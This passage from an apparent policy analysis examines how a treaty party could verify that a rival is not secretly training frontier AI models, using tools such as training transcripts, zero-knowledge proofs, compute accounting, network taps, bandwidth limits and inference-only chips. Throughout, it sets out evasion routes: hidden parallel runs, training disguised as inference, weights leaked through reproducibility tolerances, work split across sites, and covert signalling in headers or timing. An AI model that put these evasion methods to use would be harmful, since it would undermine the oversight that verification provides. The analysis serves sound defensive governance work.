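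The exception in the treaty between Arden and Belmark rewards an early start, so knowing a run's earliest possible start date is of little use to them. It would be useful under an agreement that allowed training only after a licence took effect, since a developer might otherwise finish a model before then and present it as the licensed one.

Belmark could also set an earliest and a latest date for each part of the run. It would use a new public number to help set the order of the data after each checkpoint, and publish the hash of the next checkpoint as soon as it was ready. The dates would then show how fast Belmark was training. If 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training fell between two dates a week apart, Belmark must have used at least 12,400 chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. If Belmark had declared only 5,000, Arden would know that it had also used undeclared chips.

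None of this rules out a second run. Belmark could train two models from two sets of starting weights and publish the hashes of only one, and every check on that one would succeed. The chip logs that Shavit proposes could expose the other run, because they would contain fingerprints of weights that matched no transcript. To show that there were no other runs, Shavit's method therefore relies in part on proving which runs took place.

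### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Each of these checks exposes some of Belmark's data or weights, even if only inside a shared facility or to software on Belmark's own machines. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. It is a cryptographic certificate that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The kinds researchers propose for AI are quick to check but take a great deal of computation to make.

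Proving that training took place requires especially large amounts of computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that the proof has to cover how each adjustment to the weights was calculated, as well as the model's output. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network. At that pace, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run would take about six months to prove. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving training takes around 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

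*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a different design could cut the trainer's overhead to between 2% and 10%. Most of the saving comes from proving only a sample of the computation. The trainer publishes hashes of its plan, data and starting weights, and then of intermediate results in every layer at every training step. When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer repeats it on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the results follows from the hashed values. With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of a set of results is about 1 in 10²⁰.

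The design has three types of proof. A genesis proof links the plan to real hardware. The auditor picks random items from the dataset after the trainer has committed to it, and the trainer proves that it carried out one full training step on those items from the declared starting weights. The trainer could not have known which items the auditor would pick, so the step must have taken place after the auditor chose them. Step proofs then cover sampled parts of the run. The third type enforces limits that the trainer declares at the start, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Each step adds to a running total, and the trainer cannot produce a valid proof for a step that would take the total over the limit.

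Cryptography alone would not be enough, because Belmark produces all the hashes and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want the auditor to install devices on the cables between the machines and hash the traffic independently. These devices would also reveal extra training steps, since each step involves an exchange of data that they can count. Belmark would keep its weights and data secret but would have to let foreign equipment into its data centre.

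The cost estimates assume a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion weights) and a training budget of $100 million. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones would cost roughly $326,000. Making the chips do their arithmetic in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result, would cost more, at 1.6–8.2% of the budget. If this works, the verifier would not need the tolerance for rounding errors that was one of the weaknesses forgers exploited in proof-of-learning.

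That figure is the best-tested estimate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight chips, and fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% with short passages of text and 8.2% with passages four times as long. The estimates for proving come from calculations. Nobody has yet made a zero-knowledge proof of the step that calculates the weight adjustments for a complete language model, even one with a million weights, in the arithmetic that AI chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and accept that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. They think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

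The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights for each word, which are increasingly important at the frontier. Like any random sampling, its checks can easily miss rare faults. An auditor who samples 1,000 steps out of 100,000 has only a 1% chance of finding a single false one. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 23,000. This second figure is the relevant one for claim A, because a prover that invented a run would have to falsify many steps.

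Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a finished model's performance instead. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model does on them without revealing its weights. The computation required does not depend on how long the training took. Making the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations. For Arden, this would be evidence that Belmark has a model with a certain level of ability, and hence that somebody trained one. It would not show who trained it, when, or with how much computing power, and Belmark could pass the test with a copy of someone else's model.

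### When the prover does not cooperate

Now suppose Arden suspects Belmark of a secret training run and has to make the case itself. It may have several kinds of evidence, each incomplete.

| Evidence | Existence of a run | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Chips were busy, perhaps with inference | An upper limit | Good, if readings are frequent |
| Satellite images | A suitable building exists | A rough upper limit, from its cooling and power supply | When the building went up |
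| Leaked transcript | Strong, once Arden has re-executed parts of it | Good, if the transcript is complete | Weak, unless the hashes were public at the time |
| Staff testimony | Direct, if the witness is honest and well placed | Approximate | Approximate |
| A model's outputs | Somebody trained a model | Very rough | Some training came after the latest events that the model knows of |

Power use is mainly helpful for ruling out a training run. If a chip uses one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, then 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7,000 megawatt-hours at the computing speed assumed for Belmark's chips, which is what 5,000 chips use in 58 days. A site that used much less than this in total could not have completed such a run on chips of this kind, but using more does not prove that it did, because the power might have gone to other work, such as serving hospitals. Baker and colleagues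 still list predicting a workload's power use as an open research problem, so Arden should leave a wide margin around any such estimate.

Satellite images show even less about what the chips are doing, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement to their six layers. Their value is in drawing attention to a site. Shavit observes that harmful and beneficial training use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so neither images nor power readings could show that a run broke a rule about data.

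People who worked on the run could tell Arden things that cannot be measured from outside, such as what the model was for and whether managers knew the run was illegal. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, whereas the technical layers need years of work. But a witness can lie or misremember, and an engineer who saw only one part of a project may not know its total size. Interviewers can compare several accounts to look for contradictions.

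A leak could be the strongest evidence if it includes checkpoints and data. Arden can re-execute a leaked transcript as it would one supplied by Belmark, and a match is evidence of real training whatever the leaker's motives. An internal memo about the same run would be much easier to fake. But even a genuine transcript does not show whose run it was, and Belmark could reply that Arden had trained the model itself in order to frame Belmark. Arden would need something linking the transcript to Belmark, such as a signature. The weight logs that Shavit wants chips to keep would be better still, because they would tie a checkpoint to a particular chip. In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

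If Belmark starts using the new model, the outputs prove that a model exists and may hint at its age. A model that can describe an election in March without looking it up must have had some training after the election, but that may have been a brief update to a much older model. Arden also cannot easily identify the training data from the outputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites work showing that tests of whether a model trained on a specific record cannot reliably confirm or refute it, particularly for large models. A surprisingly capable model suggests a large run, but Belmark may have copied the model from somebody else.

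These kinds of evidence are more convincing together. Meter readings could date a busy period and put an upper limit on the work done, and an engineer could then say that the work was training. If a leaked checkpoint matched the engineer's account, Belmark would have to explain the readings, the account and the checkpoint.

### When a run has started

The treaty's exception for a run "already under way at signing" is hard to apply because, on its first day, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP involves the same operations as a small experiment. In 14 hours, 5,000 chips perform about 10²³ FLOP of training, which might be a complete experiment or the first three-hundredth of Belmark's run. The weights and the chips' activity could be identical in the two cases, with the only difference being what Belmark intends to do next.

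Belmark's run would take 58 days to reach the FLOP limit. A verifier that finds an undeclared run like this in its second week has found a breach of the duty to declare, and perhaps grounds for suspicion, but the run has not yet reached the limit.

If the first update of the weights counted as the start, Belmark could begin 20 small runs shortly before signing, publish hashes for all of them, and decide later which one to continue. At 10²³ FLOP each, the runs would together occupy 5,000 chips for less than 12 days. Every transcript would be genuine. Arden could make this tactic harder by requiring a minimum amount of finished work, say 5% of the planned total. Belmark would then need almost nine days of training for each run it wanted to keep as an option, and 20 such runs would take as much computation as the whole planned run. An honest developer that had started the day before signing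 would not have its run counted as started, but the two sides could anticipate this when they negotiated.

A percentage has meaning only if Belmark has declared a total. The limits in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal could provide one, since the trainer commits to a maximum number of FLOP before the first step and cannot later produce valid proofs beyond it. A simple hash of the plan would be weaker but is available now, and it would at least stop Belmark from later claiming that a small experiment had always been the start of something larger.

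Continued training raises the opposite problem, since a run can have too many possible starting points. If Belmark starts from the weights of an earlier model after signing, it could argue that the run began when it trained that model, years before. It could also train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, declare the run finished, and start a "new" run of the same size from the resulting weights. The total compute used for the final model would then be well over the limit, even though each run was under it. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by applying its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to cumulative training compute, and the treaty could do the same.

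Arden would then need evidence about every earlier stage. Jia and colleagues require a "chain of trust", in which a transcript that starts from existing weights must come with a proof for those weights, and so on back to a random start. Without it, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have had a lucky starting point. But uncertainty builds up along the chain. An honest prover with a 95% chance of passing the check on each stage has only an 86% chance of passing all three checks in a three-stage history. Older models may have no usable transcript because nobody asked their developers to keep one.

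The treaty would also have to allow for changes of plan. Choi and colleagues' scheme lets a developer add datasets during a run, with a new seed for each, so Belmark would not have to commit to all its data at the start. But if Belmark could also raise the declared total later, the exception would no longer limit its training. The safest rule for Arden is to fix the total and the list of exempt runs at signing, let Belmark update the rest of the plan by publishing new hashes, and treat any training beyond the declared total as a new run.

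## Showing that known chips are not being used for training

Belmark's hospital cluster is on its list, so Arden knows where the 5,000 chips are, and the treaty could let inspectors visit them. But an inspector standing beside a running server cannot see whether it is answering a doctor's question or training a new model.

### Chips that are switched off

Claim C is easiest to prove if Belmark turns the cluster off. A chip without power can't compute, so Arden only has to check that the power stays off and the chips stay where they are. *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against large-scale training, requires owners to power down chips if the treaty's inspection agency decides it cannot verify what the chips are doing. Inspectors or approved instruments must then continually confirm that the chips remain off.

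Inspectors can use an electricity meter to limit how much training a dormant site could have hidden. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7,000 megawatt-hours on chips like Belmark's. If the dormant site draws an average of 4 kilowatts for lights and alarms, it uses 70 megawatt-hours over the two years of the treaty. Even if all of that had secretly gone to the chips, they could have done only 1% of the forbidden run. The meter would not detect training on chips moved to another building, so inspectors would also have to count the chips and seal the racks.

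Shutting down the chips provides this certainty but does Belmark serious harm, even if it is honest. Its hospitals and banks lose AI services that the treaty permits, and if the chips have a working life of five years, a two-year shutdown wastes 40% of it. Governments that want to keep using existing models will probably prefer a rule that bans training and allows inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule for a temporary pause that would require companies to use all their compute for inference. Belmark would then have to prove that its chips ran only inference, which is much harder than proving that they did nothing.

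### How training differs from inference

Training a model and running it both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that put such multiplications at over 90% of a language model's arithmetic. The type of arithmetic is therefore little help in telling the two apart, but they differ in how the chips work together.

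Training and inference differ most clearly in their network traffic. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training, each chip works on its own share of the examples, then must share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin. These results are adjustments to the weights and can run to many gigabytes. In inference, a question comes in and an answer goes out, usually as a few kilobytes of text. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analysis posted online, the fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. From Google's monthly text traffic, the post estimates that a rack equivalent to 100 high-end chips needs only about 20 kilobytes a second of incoming text for inference. The contrast holds between racks, but chips within a rack may exchange a lot of data during inference too, because a large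 model does not fit on one chip.

Training and inference also differ in when they use power. Training chips compute at the same time and then wait for one another, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in step, day and night, for weeks. Inference load depends on when customers send requests, so Belmark's cluster should be busy when the hospitals are busy and quieter at night.

The load on each chip also differs between training and answering queries. A model writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each one, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Wing VC's *The Inference Unbundling* reports that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, sustains fewer than 50 trillion operations a second when writing answers, out of a rated 990 trillion. In training, the same chip might manage 400 trillion.

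A verifier could use a program to classify workloads from such measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that this will be difficult with power readings alone when the prover is a state, and more feasible if the prover gives temporary access to its code, so that the verifier can record what each honest workload looks like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that work warns that indirect methods of this kind are hard to make robust against an opponent. The prover can organise its work to look less suspicious if it accepts slower training. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on honest data centres may therefore do much worse on a dishonest one. A more useful measure would be how much the prover has to slow training down to disguise it.

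False alarms are also a problem, because following up each one may expose patient records or trade secrets. If the classifier mistakes one innocent chip-day in a thousand for training, Arden gets five false alarms a day from 5,000 chips, or about 3,650 over the treaty's two-year term. Arden can ignore most of them if it waits for a pattern, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cannot be brief and needs about 400 chips even when spread over the full two years.

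Monfared and colleagues tried a more active approach, in which the verifier sends a chip a puzzle requiring a known amount of work, then times the answer. A chip that is busy with something else answers late. One puzzle occupies the units that multiply matrices, and another tests whether data are really in the chip's own memory. The method needs no trusted software on the chip, but Monfared and colleagues call its results heuristic indicators and do not claim that they would withstand a determined adversary. The puzzles also use electricity and take time from real work, so they are better suited to chips that the prover says are idle than to chips serving customers.

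### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Generating those attempts is inference, and it takes up most of the computation. The chips that do this exchange text and spend their time generating it, so from outside they look like chips running a popular chatbot. Only the periodic weight updates produce the network traffic typical of training, and those can run on a small share of the chips or at another site.

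Belmark could therefore truthfully say that every chip in the hospital cluster did only inference, even if the cluster had done most of the computation for a forbidden training run. The treaty would need a narrower claim, for example that the chips ran only approved models and that nobody used the outputs for training.

A claim that known chips are not being used for training can be checked, because records can show two differences between inference for training and inference for customers. In training, the weights on the chips keep changing as the new model learns, whereas a hospital service may use the same weights for months. The outputs are also used for training instead of going to a customer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record for every inference job whether its output feeds into training. In the paper's example of a company's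 accounts, 2% of all compute both serves customers and supplies training material.

### Snapshots of the weights

The fingerprints of chip memory that Shavit proposed in 2023 would show whether the weights on a chip are changing, so Arden would no longer have to guess from a power curve. If a chip serves a fixed model, every fingerprint should match some part of that model. If the chip is training, or generating attempts for reinforcement learning with successive versions of a model, the fingerprints keep changing and match nothing that Belmark has declared.

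The snapshots can be infrequent because training takes so long. Suppose each chip takes one every 30 days on average, at unpredictable times. If Belmark used all 5,000 chips for the 58 days that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires, about 14% of them would take no snapshot, and the other 86% would hold at least one fingerprint from the run. Arden would need to inspect only about a sixth more chips than if every misused chip held such a fingerprint.

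The software that takes the snapshots is hard to trust. Monfared and colleagues point out that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a separate secure processor attached to each chip could get around this problem. The processor would save the snapshots and compare the chip's memory with the declared work, and a casing around both would destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. The report estimated in November 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and that owners could fit it to existing chips.

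### Compute accounting

Snapshots record what was in a chip's memory but not how hard the chip was working. Compute accounting measures how much of the cluster's available time went to permitted work. Belmark's 5,000 chips provide 120,000 chip-hours a day. If Arden can confirm that permitted work filled 118,000 of these, the other 2,000 are equivalent to about 83 chips working around the clock. In two years, 83 chips could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well under the limit.

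A full scheme works as follows:

1. Inspectors count the chips and measure their speed, which gives the cluster's capacity.
2. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, hash everything that the servers send and receive and note the time. Arden gets the hashes, and Belmark keeps the data.
3. Arden later picks some of the hashes at random, and Belmark has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility.
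4. The facility gives the recorded questions to the declared model and checks that the recorded answers come out.
5. It also measures how much chip time this sample of the work takes. Arden scales the figure up to all the traffic.
6. Arden subtracts the result from the cluster's capacity. The remainder is unexplained.

The arithmetic of random checks is the same for records as for chips. If 3,000 records all pass, Arden can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the traffic is false, so this part of the error is easy to reduce.

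The estimate of chip time is harder to improve, and taking more samples does not make it more accurate. A chip that answers many questions at once needs less time for each than a chip that answers a few, so the facility may misjudge how long the original work took. Arden also has to measure time rather than count operations. A chip writing text performs less than 5% of the operations it is rated for, so a count of operations would make a cluster fully occupied with inference seem to have more than 95% of its capacity to spare.

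In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of a company's compute is idle because some chips are spares, some are broken and some are in new racks that are not yet in use. If an auditor took the company's word for this, the gap in verification would be larger than many schemes could tolerate. Belmark should be able to close most of that gap by switching idle chips off and letting Arden read the meter.

To see how much the remainder matters, take a larger site with 100,000 chips of the H100 class, where the verifier has accounted for 95% of the time. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips. At 40% of its rated speed, each does 0.4 × 990 × 10¹² operations a second, and six months has about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds:

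5,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times the limit in the treaty between Arden and Belmark.

| Unexplained share of 100,000 chips | Equivalent in chips | Possible training in six months | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days |
| 5% | 5,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 years |

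To rule out a forbidden run at this site over two years, Arden would have to account for all but 0.4% of the chips' time. No published scheme is claimed to be that accurate.

A 5% gap looks much less alarming if the aim is to stop the next frontier model. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. With 5,000 chips of the same kind, a cheater would need at least seven years. But the number of chips in a 5% gap grows with the total stock. The same online post that compared network traffic puts Google's stock at roughly three million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and 5% of those would be 150,000 chips, enough for a frontier run. A verifier should therefore set its target as a number of chips and work out the allowed percentage from that.

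### Designs for rival states

Neither state will trust a device built by the other, a problem that two designs from 2026 address but the six steps do not. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes the worst case for both sides, in which the prover is a government working with all its companies to cheat and the verifier is another government trying to steal the prover's models.

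Cankaya proposes collecting evidence separately from judging it. Simple taps hash the traffic, and the confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. For the random checks, the prover supplies the data to fast computers in a room with no outside connection, and they repeat the work. Small, simple computers that each side has built for itself then compare the results and release only an answer in a format agreed in advance. The two sides do not have to trust the same chip, although guards and inspectors still have to make sure nobody rewires anything.

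Cankaya thinks that totals, such as a site's training FLOP or its ratio of training to inference, reveal too little about compliance, and wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. The hardest breach to catch would be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and Cankaya argues that a system able to catch this could also catch covert training. The targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to use parts already on the market so that installation takes weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the system, and the paper describing it is a draft that invites experts to find its mistakes.

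The other design, published at Oxford with the same lead author, is narrower. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes the content of all messages and uses random numbers that both sides help generate to overwrite the parts of the headers where someone could hide information. It also evens out the timing of messages, since a pattern of delays could carry a code. A passive glass splitter sends the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

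This device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre. It monitors only what enters and leaves, so it does not directly prevent the work itself. Under a treaty that bans the training itself, Belmark would still be in breach if it trained a model and kept it in the data centre, where it could use it. Cankaya and colleagues see taps on the internal cables as a further defence. Those cables carry far more data, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering questions, such as whether the light signal in a fibre needs amplifying after a tap has split it.

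Neither design has to make every breach impossible. A state that wants to stay in the agreement must keep its cheating secret, and according to Cankaya, it is deterred once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If Belmark would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain by cheating, a detection chance of a little over 10% should be enough.

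This calculation assumes that Arden can tell cheating from a fault. When a hash does not match, the cause may be a covert program, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Exposure will do Belmark little harm if it can always blame a fault, but the treaty will soon collapse if Arden treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before they rely on it, and to agree on increasingly intrusive inquiries that end in a definite finding of cheating or a fault.

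### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof could replace the secure room. Cankaya keeps this as a second plan for when such proofs become practical. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that brings them closer. It produces a proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply, and Anthropic built it with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each word fragment.

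The prover first commits to the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The team also proved that the protocol is sound using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but does not promise that the working code matches the protocol exactly.

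With that much overhead, no operator would prove every reply. If Belmark proved one in a thousand replies, chosen at random, it would add 7–9% to the chip time it spends on inference, which is close to the overhead that Cankaya considers acceptable.

For claim C, the proof is limited because it links a reply to a set of weights but does not show which chip did the work, when, or what else the chip was doing. Belmark could give Arden a valid proof for every reply it had ever sent to a hospital and still have used half of its chips for training. The proofs show that the declared work is correct. To show that it is also complete, Arden still needs the taps, so that Belmark cannot choose which replies to prove, and still needs to subtract the declared work from total capacity.

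### Auditing a company's compute

Dean and Larsen apply accounting to a company that an auditor can enter, which allows much simpler tools. They want to slow AI development by moving compute from research on more capable models to other uses, mainly serving customers. In their illustration, a limit reduces the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers to 51%.

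The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type, user and, for research, code and data. It converts chip-hours on different chips to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects picked at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabelled projects had used a tenth of the compute reported as non-capabilities, there would be a 96% chance that the 30 included at least one of them. Whether readers recognised it would depend on how honest the description was. An outside auditor then checks the disclosure.

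Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would withstand serious pressure to cheat. With additional measures, they expect an error of about 6% even under such pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a declared research share of 20% could really be 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. The same error would be too big for a ban on training, because on a site with 100,000 H100s it would leave 6,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in seven weeks.

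Dean and Larsen worry particularly about compute that a company uses outside its own accounts and about capabilities research that it labels as something else, because both can happen without anybody telling an outright lie. Many research projects improve both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, but admit that they cannot give a crisp definition. Re-execution would not settle disputes about how to classify a project, since it can confirm which program ran but not why somebody ran it.

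AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further in relying on people, arguing that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new verification technology. This would save years of engineering, but it would also show a rival's auditors the secrets that Cankaya's design is meant to protect, and it would help only at companies the auditors can enter.

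### Classes of evasion

Belmark could break a ban on training with known chips in three broad ways, and each requires Arden to limit a different quantity.

| Class of evasion | Quantity to bound | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed work | The share of declared work that is false, and the share of outgoing data that re-execution cannot reproduce | Random re-execution or proofs |
| Unexplained capacity | Chip-hours left after subtracting verified work | Compute accounting, and meters on idle chips |
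| Work split across sites | The unexplained total over all sites, and the data that can move between them | Combined accounts and bandwidth limits |

Detecting misdescribed work depends largely on how exactly the facility can reproduce an answer. As with training, rounding errors force the verifier to accept small mismatches, in this case an occasional different word. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that current prototypes tolerate mismatches in about 1% of the output, and warns that undeclared data could leave through them. It calls for a tolerance of less than 0.01%.

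A rack that sends 100 kilobytes a second and has a 1% leak could leak 1 kilobyte a second. At that rate, it would need about three years to leak a 100-gigabyte model, but 1,000 racks at a large site could together leak it in 28 hours. With a 0.01% leak, the 1,000 racks would need almost four months.

A comment on *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* disputes that the 1% is usable, because a verifier can judge whole answers and measure how improbable each unexpected word is. A different model's output would then stand out even if single words did not. The comment also notes that software can make inference exactly repeatable. The first attempt had a 60% overhead, which its developer thought he could reduce.

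A prover that splits work across sites could pass a check at every site but fail it for the country as a whole. If Belmark had twenty sites of 5,000 chips and Arden could account for 95% of the chip time at each, the gap at each site would be equivalent to 250 chips, too few to reach 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty ended. Across all twenty sites, the gaps would add up to 5,000 chips. Arden therefore has to add up the gaps before comparing them with the limit. It should not assume that errors at different sites cancel out, because a cheating prover would bias them all in the same direction.

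Reinforcement learning makes training easier to divide, because the chips that adjust the weights can be far from the chips that make the attempts. According to the online post, verifiers could easily overlook hidden chips amounting to 5% of a country's compute, so they should account for more than 95% of the work on known chips. If the unexplained share of the known compute is smaller than the hidden compute, it adds little to what a cheater already has.

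### Bandwidth limits

Arden could also make large training runs impractical, which would reduce the need to check what each chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the connections between chips as especially promising. Belmark would divide its cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with connections inside each group fast enough for the chips to share a large model. Connections out of the group would be just fast enough to carry questions and answers, making it impractical to combine groups for a large training run.

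At the speed assumed for Belmark's chips, one group of 128 would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so no group could break the limit alone during the two-year treaty. Several groups would have to train together and exchange adjustments to the weights. Sending ten gigabytes of adjustments takes 0.025 seconds over a cable that carries 400 gigabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, five times the online post's estimate of what a rack needs for incoming text, it takes 28 hours. Training takes at least thousands of sequential steps, and the first thousand exchanges alone would take over three years.

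Inspectors can check this arrangement without seeing Belmark's code or its patients' data. They need physical access, an inventory of the cables and a simple device that limits the flow of data. Belmark would lose some flexibility, because images, video and very long documents could exceed a limit designed for text.

The protection depends on training needing much more communication than inference, which is becoming less true. For ordinary commercial reasons, researchers are developing distributed training methods that exchange data less often or in smaller amounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of around 5,000 chips in different places may be able to carry out a large training run together. Reinforcement learning needs even less communication.

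*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that basic limits might barely slow training. It predicts a delay of at least a year if verifiers add one of three stricter measures: accounting for over 95% of the compute, reducing the leak below 0.01%, or wiping the servers' memory every few minutes. No prototype had met these thresholds when the post appeared, though a later note says it would be feasible to develop them on short notice. The post also warns that powerful AI might quickly invent training methods that need very little communication. A treaty that relies on bandwidth limits would need a way to lower them as methods improve, down to the point where they begin to interfere with inference.

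### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building limits on training into chips. Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which restrict operations that training requires. The new chips could also block any model that has not passed agreed safety standards. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones came into use. The pause in frontier training might last ten years.

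This would let Belmark make a claim about a chip's design instead of about two years of activity. If the chip could not train a model, Arden would not need to know how it had been used. Inspectors would check a few factories instead of thousands of server racks. Fithian and Holliday rely on the industry being concentrated. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and a single German company supplies their mirrors.

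The start-up Taalas already makes something close to the most extreme version, a chip called the HC1 with the weights of one small Llama model etched permanently into the silicon. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the company reports about 17,000 word fragments a second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200. The model is not completely fixed, because the chip still has some ordinary memory, which can hold small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour. In an article for Mint, three of the people who wrote the October proposal say that few customers want such chips today because frontier models go out of date so quickly, but a pause would remove that drawback.

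Specialising chips for inference is not enough to rule out training. MIRI notes that some inference chips on the market would probably be inefficient at training, if they worked at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway. In reinforcement learning, an inference-only chip that accepts any weights could still generate the attempts that a training run learns from, while a small number of older chips adjusted the weights. The restriction to approved models is therefore essential to the plan, although Holliday presents it as optional.

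Arden would also have to believe that the chips are what Belmark says they are. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An adversary could alter a circuit in ways an inspector would struggle to see, and nobody can repair the flaw once the chip leaves the factory. Cankaya and colleagues' design avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on any chip that both sides have to trust. The October proposal cannot avoid it, and acknowledges that it therefore needs close monitoring of the factories.

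The Mint article lists other weaknesses. The stock of existing chips is large, and the pause may not last unless states first take a complete enough census of it. More efficient training methods would let a cheater do more with fewer old chips, making a breach easier to hide over time. The companies whose models were approved at the start could become privileged monopolists. To keep some research going, the article suggests internationally governed sites where scientists could openly use training-capable chips, but each site would need the kind of accounting that the new chips were supposed to make unnecessary.

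Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the technical and political effort into proving that chips do only inference, whether by re-execution or by cryptographic proof. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which Lui considers technically harder but which would allow some training to continue. The treaty between Arden and Belmark permits training runs below 10²⁵ FLOP, and a cluster of inference-only chips could not do any of them. Both states would also have a mix of old and new chips until the old ones wear out, and the chips that can still train would need all the older checks.

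## Showing that no undeclared chips are in use

Even if Arden accounted for every hour of every chip on Belmark's list, it would still know nothing about the warehouse, because the readings from the hospital cluster would be the same whether or not the warehouse existed. Only something that passes between the two sites, such as data or spare parts, could reveal the warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that verifiers who cannot find hidden sites monitor only the compute that each party chooses to show.

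Arden can search for hidden data centres, or work out how many chips Belmark should have and ask to see them all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on the chip count. Few companies make AI chips, whereas hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and Belmark could split a single training run across many small ones.

### Counting chips from the factory

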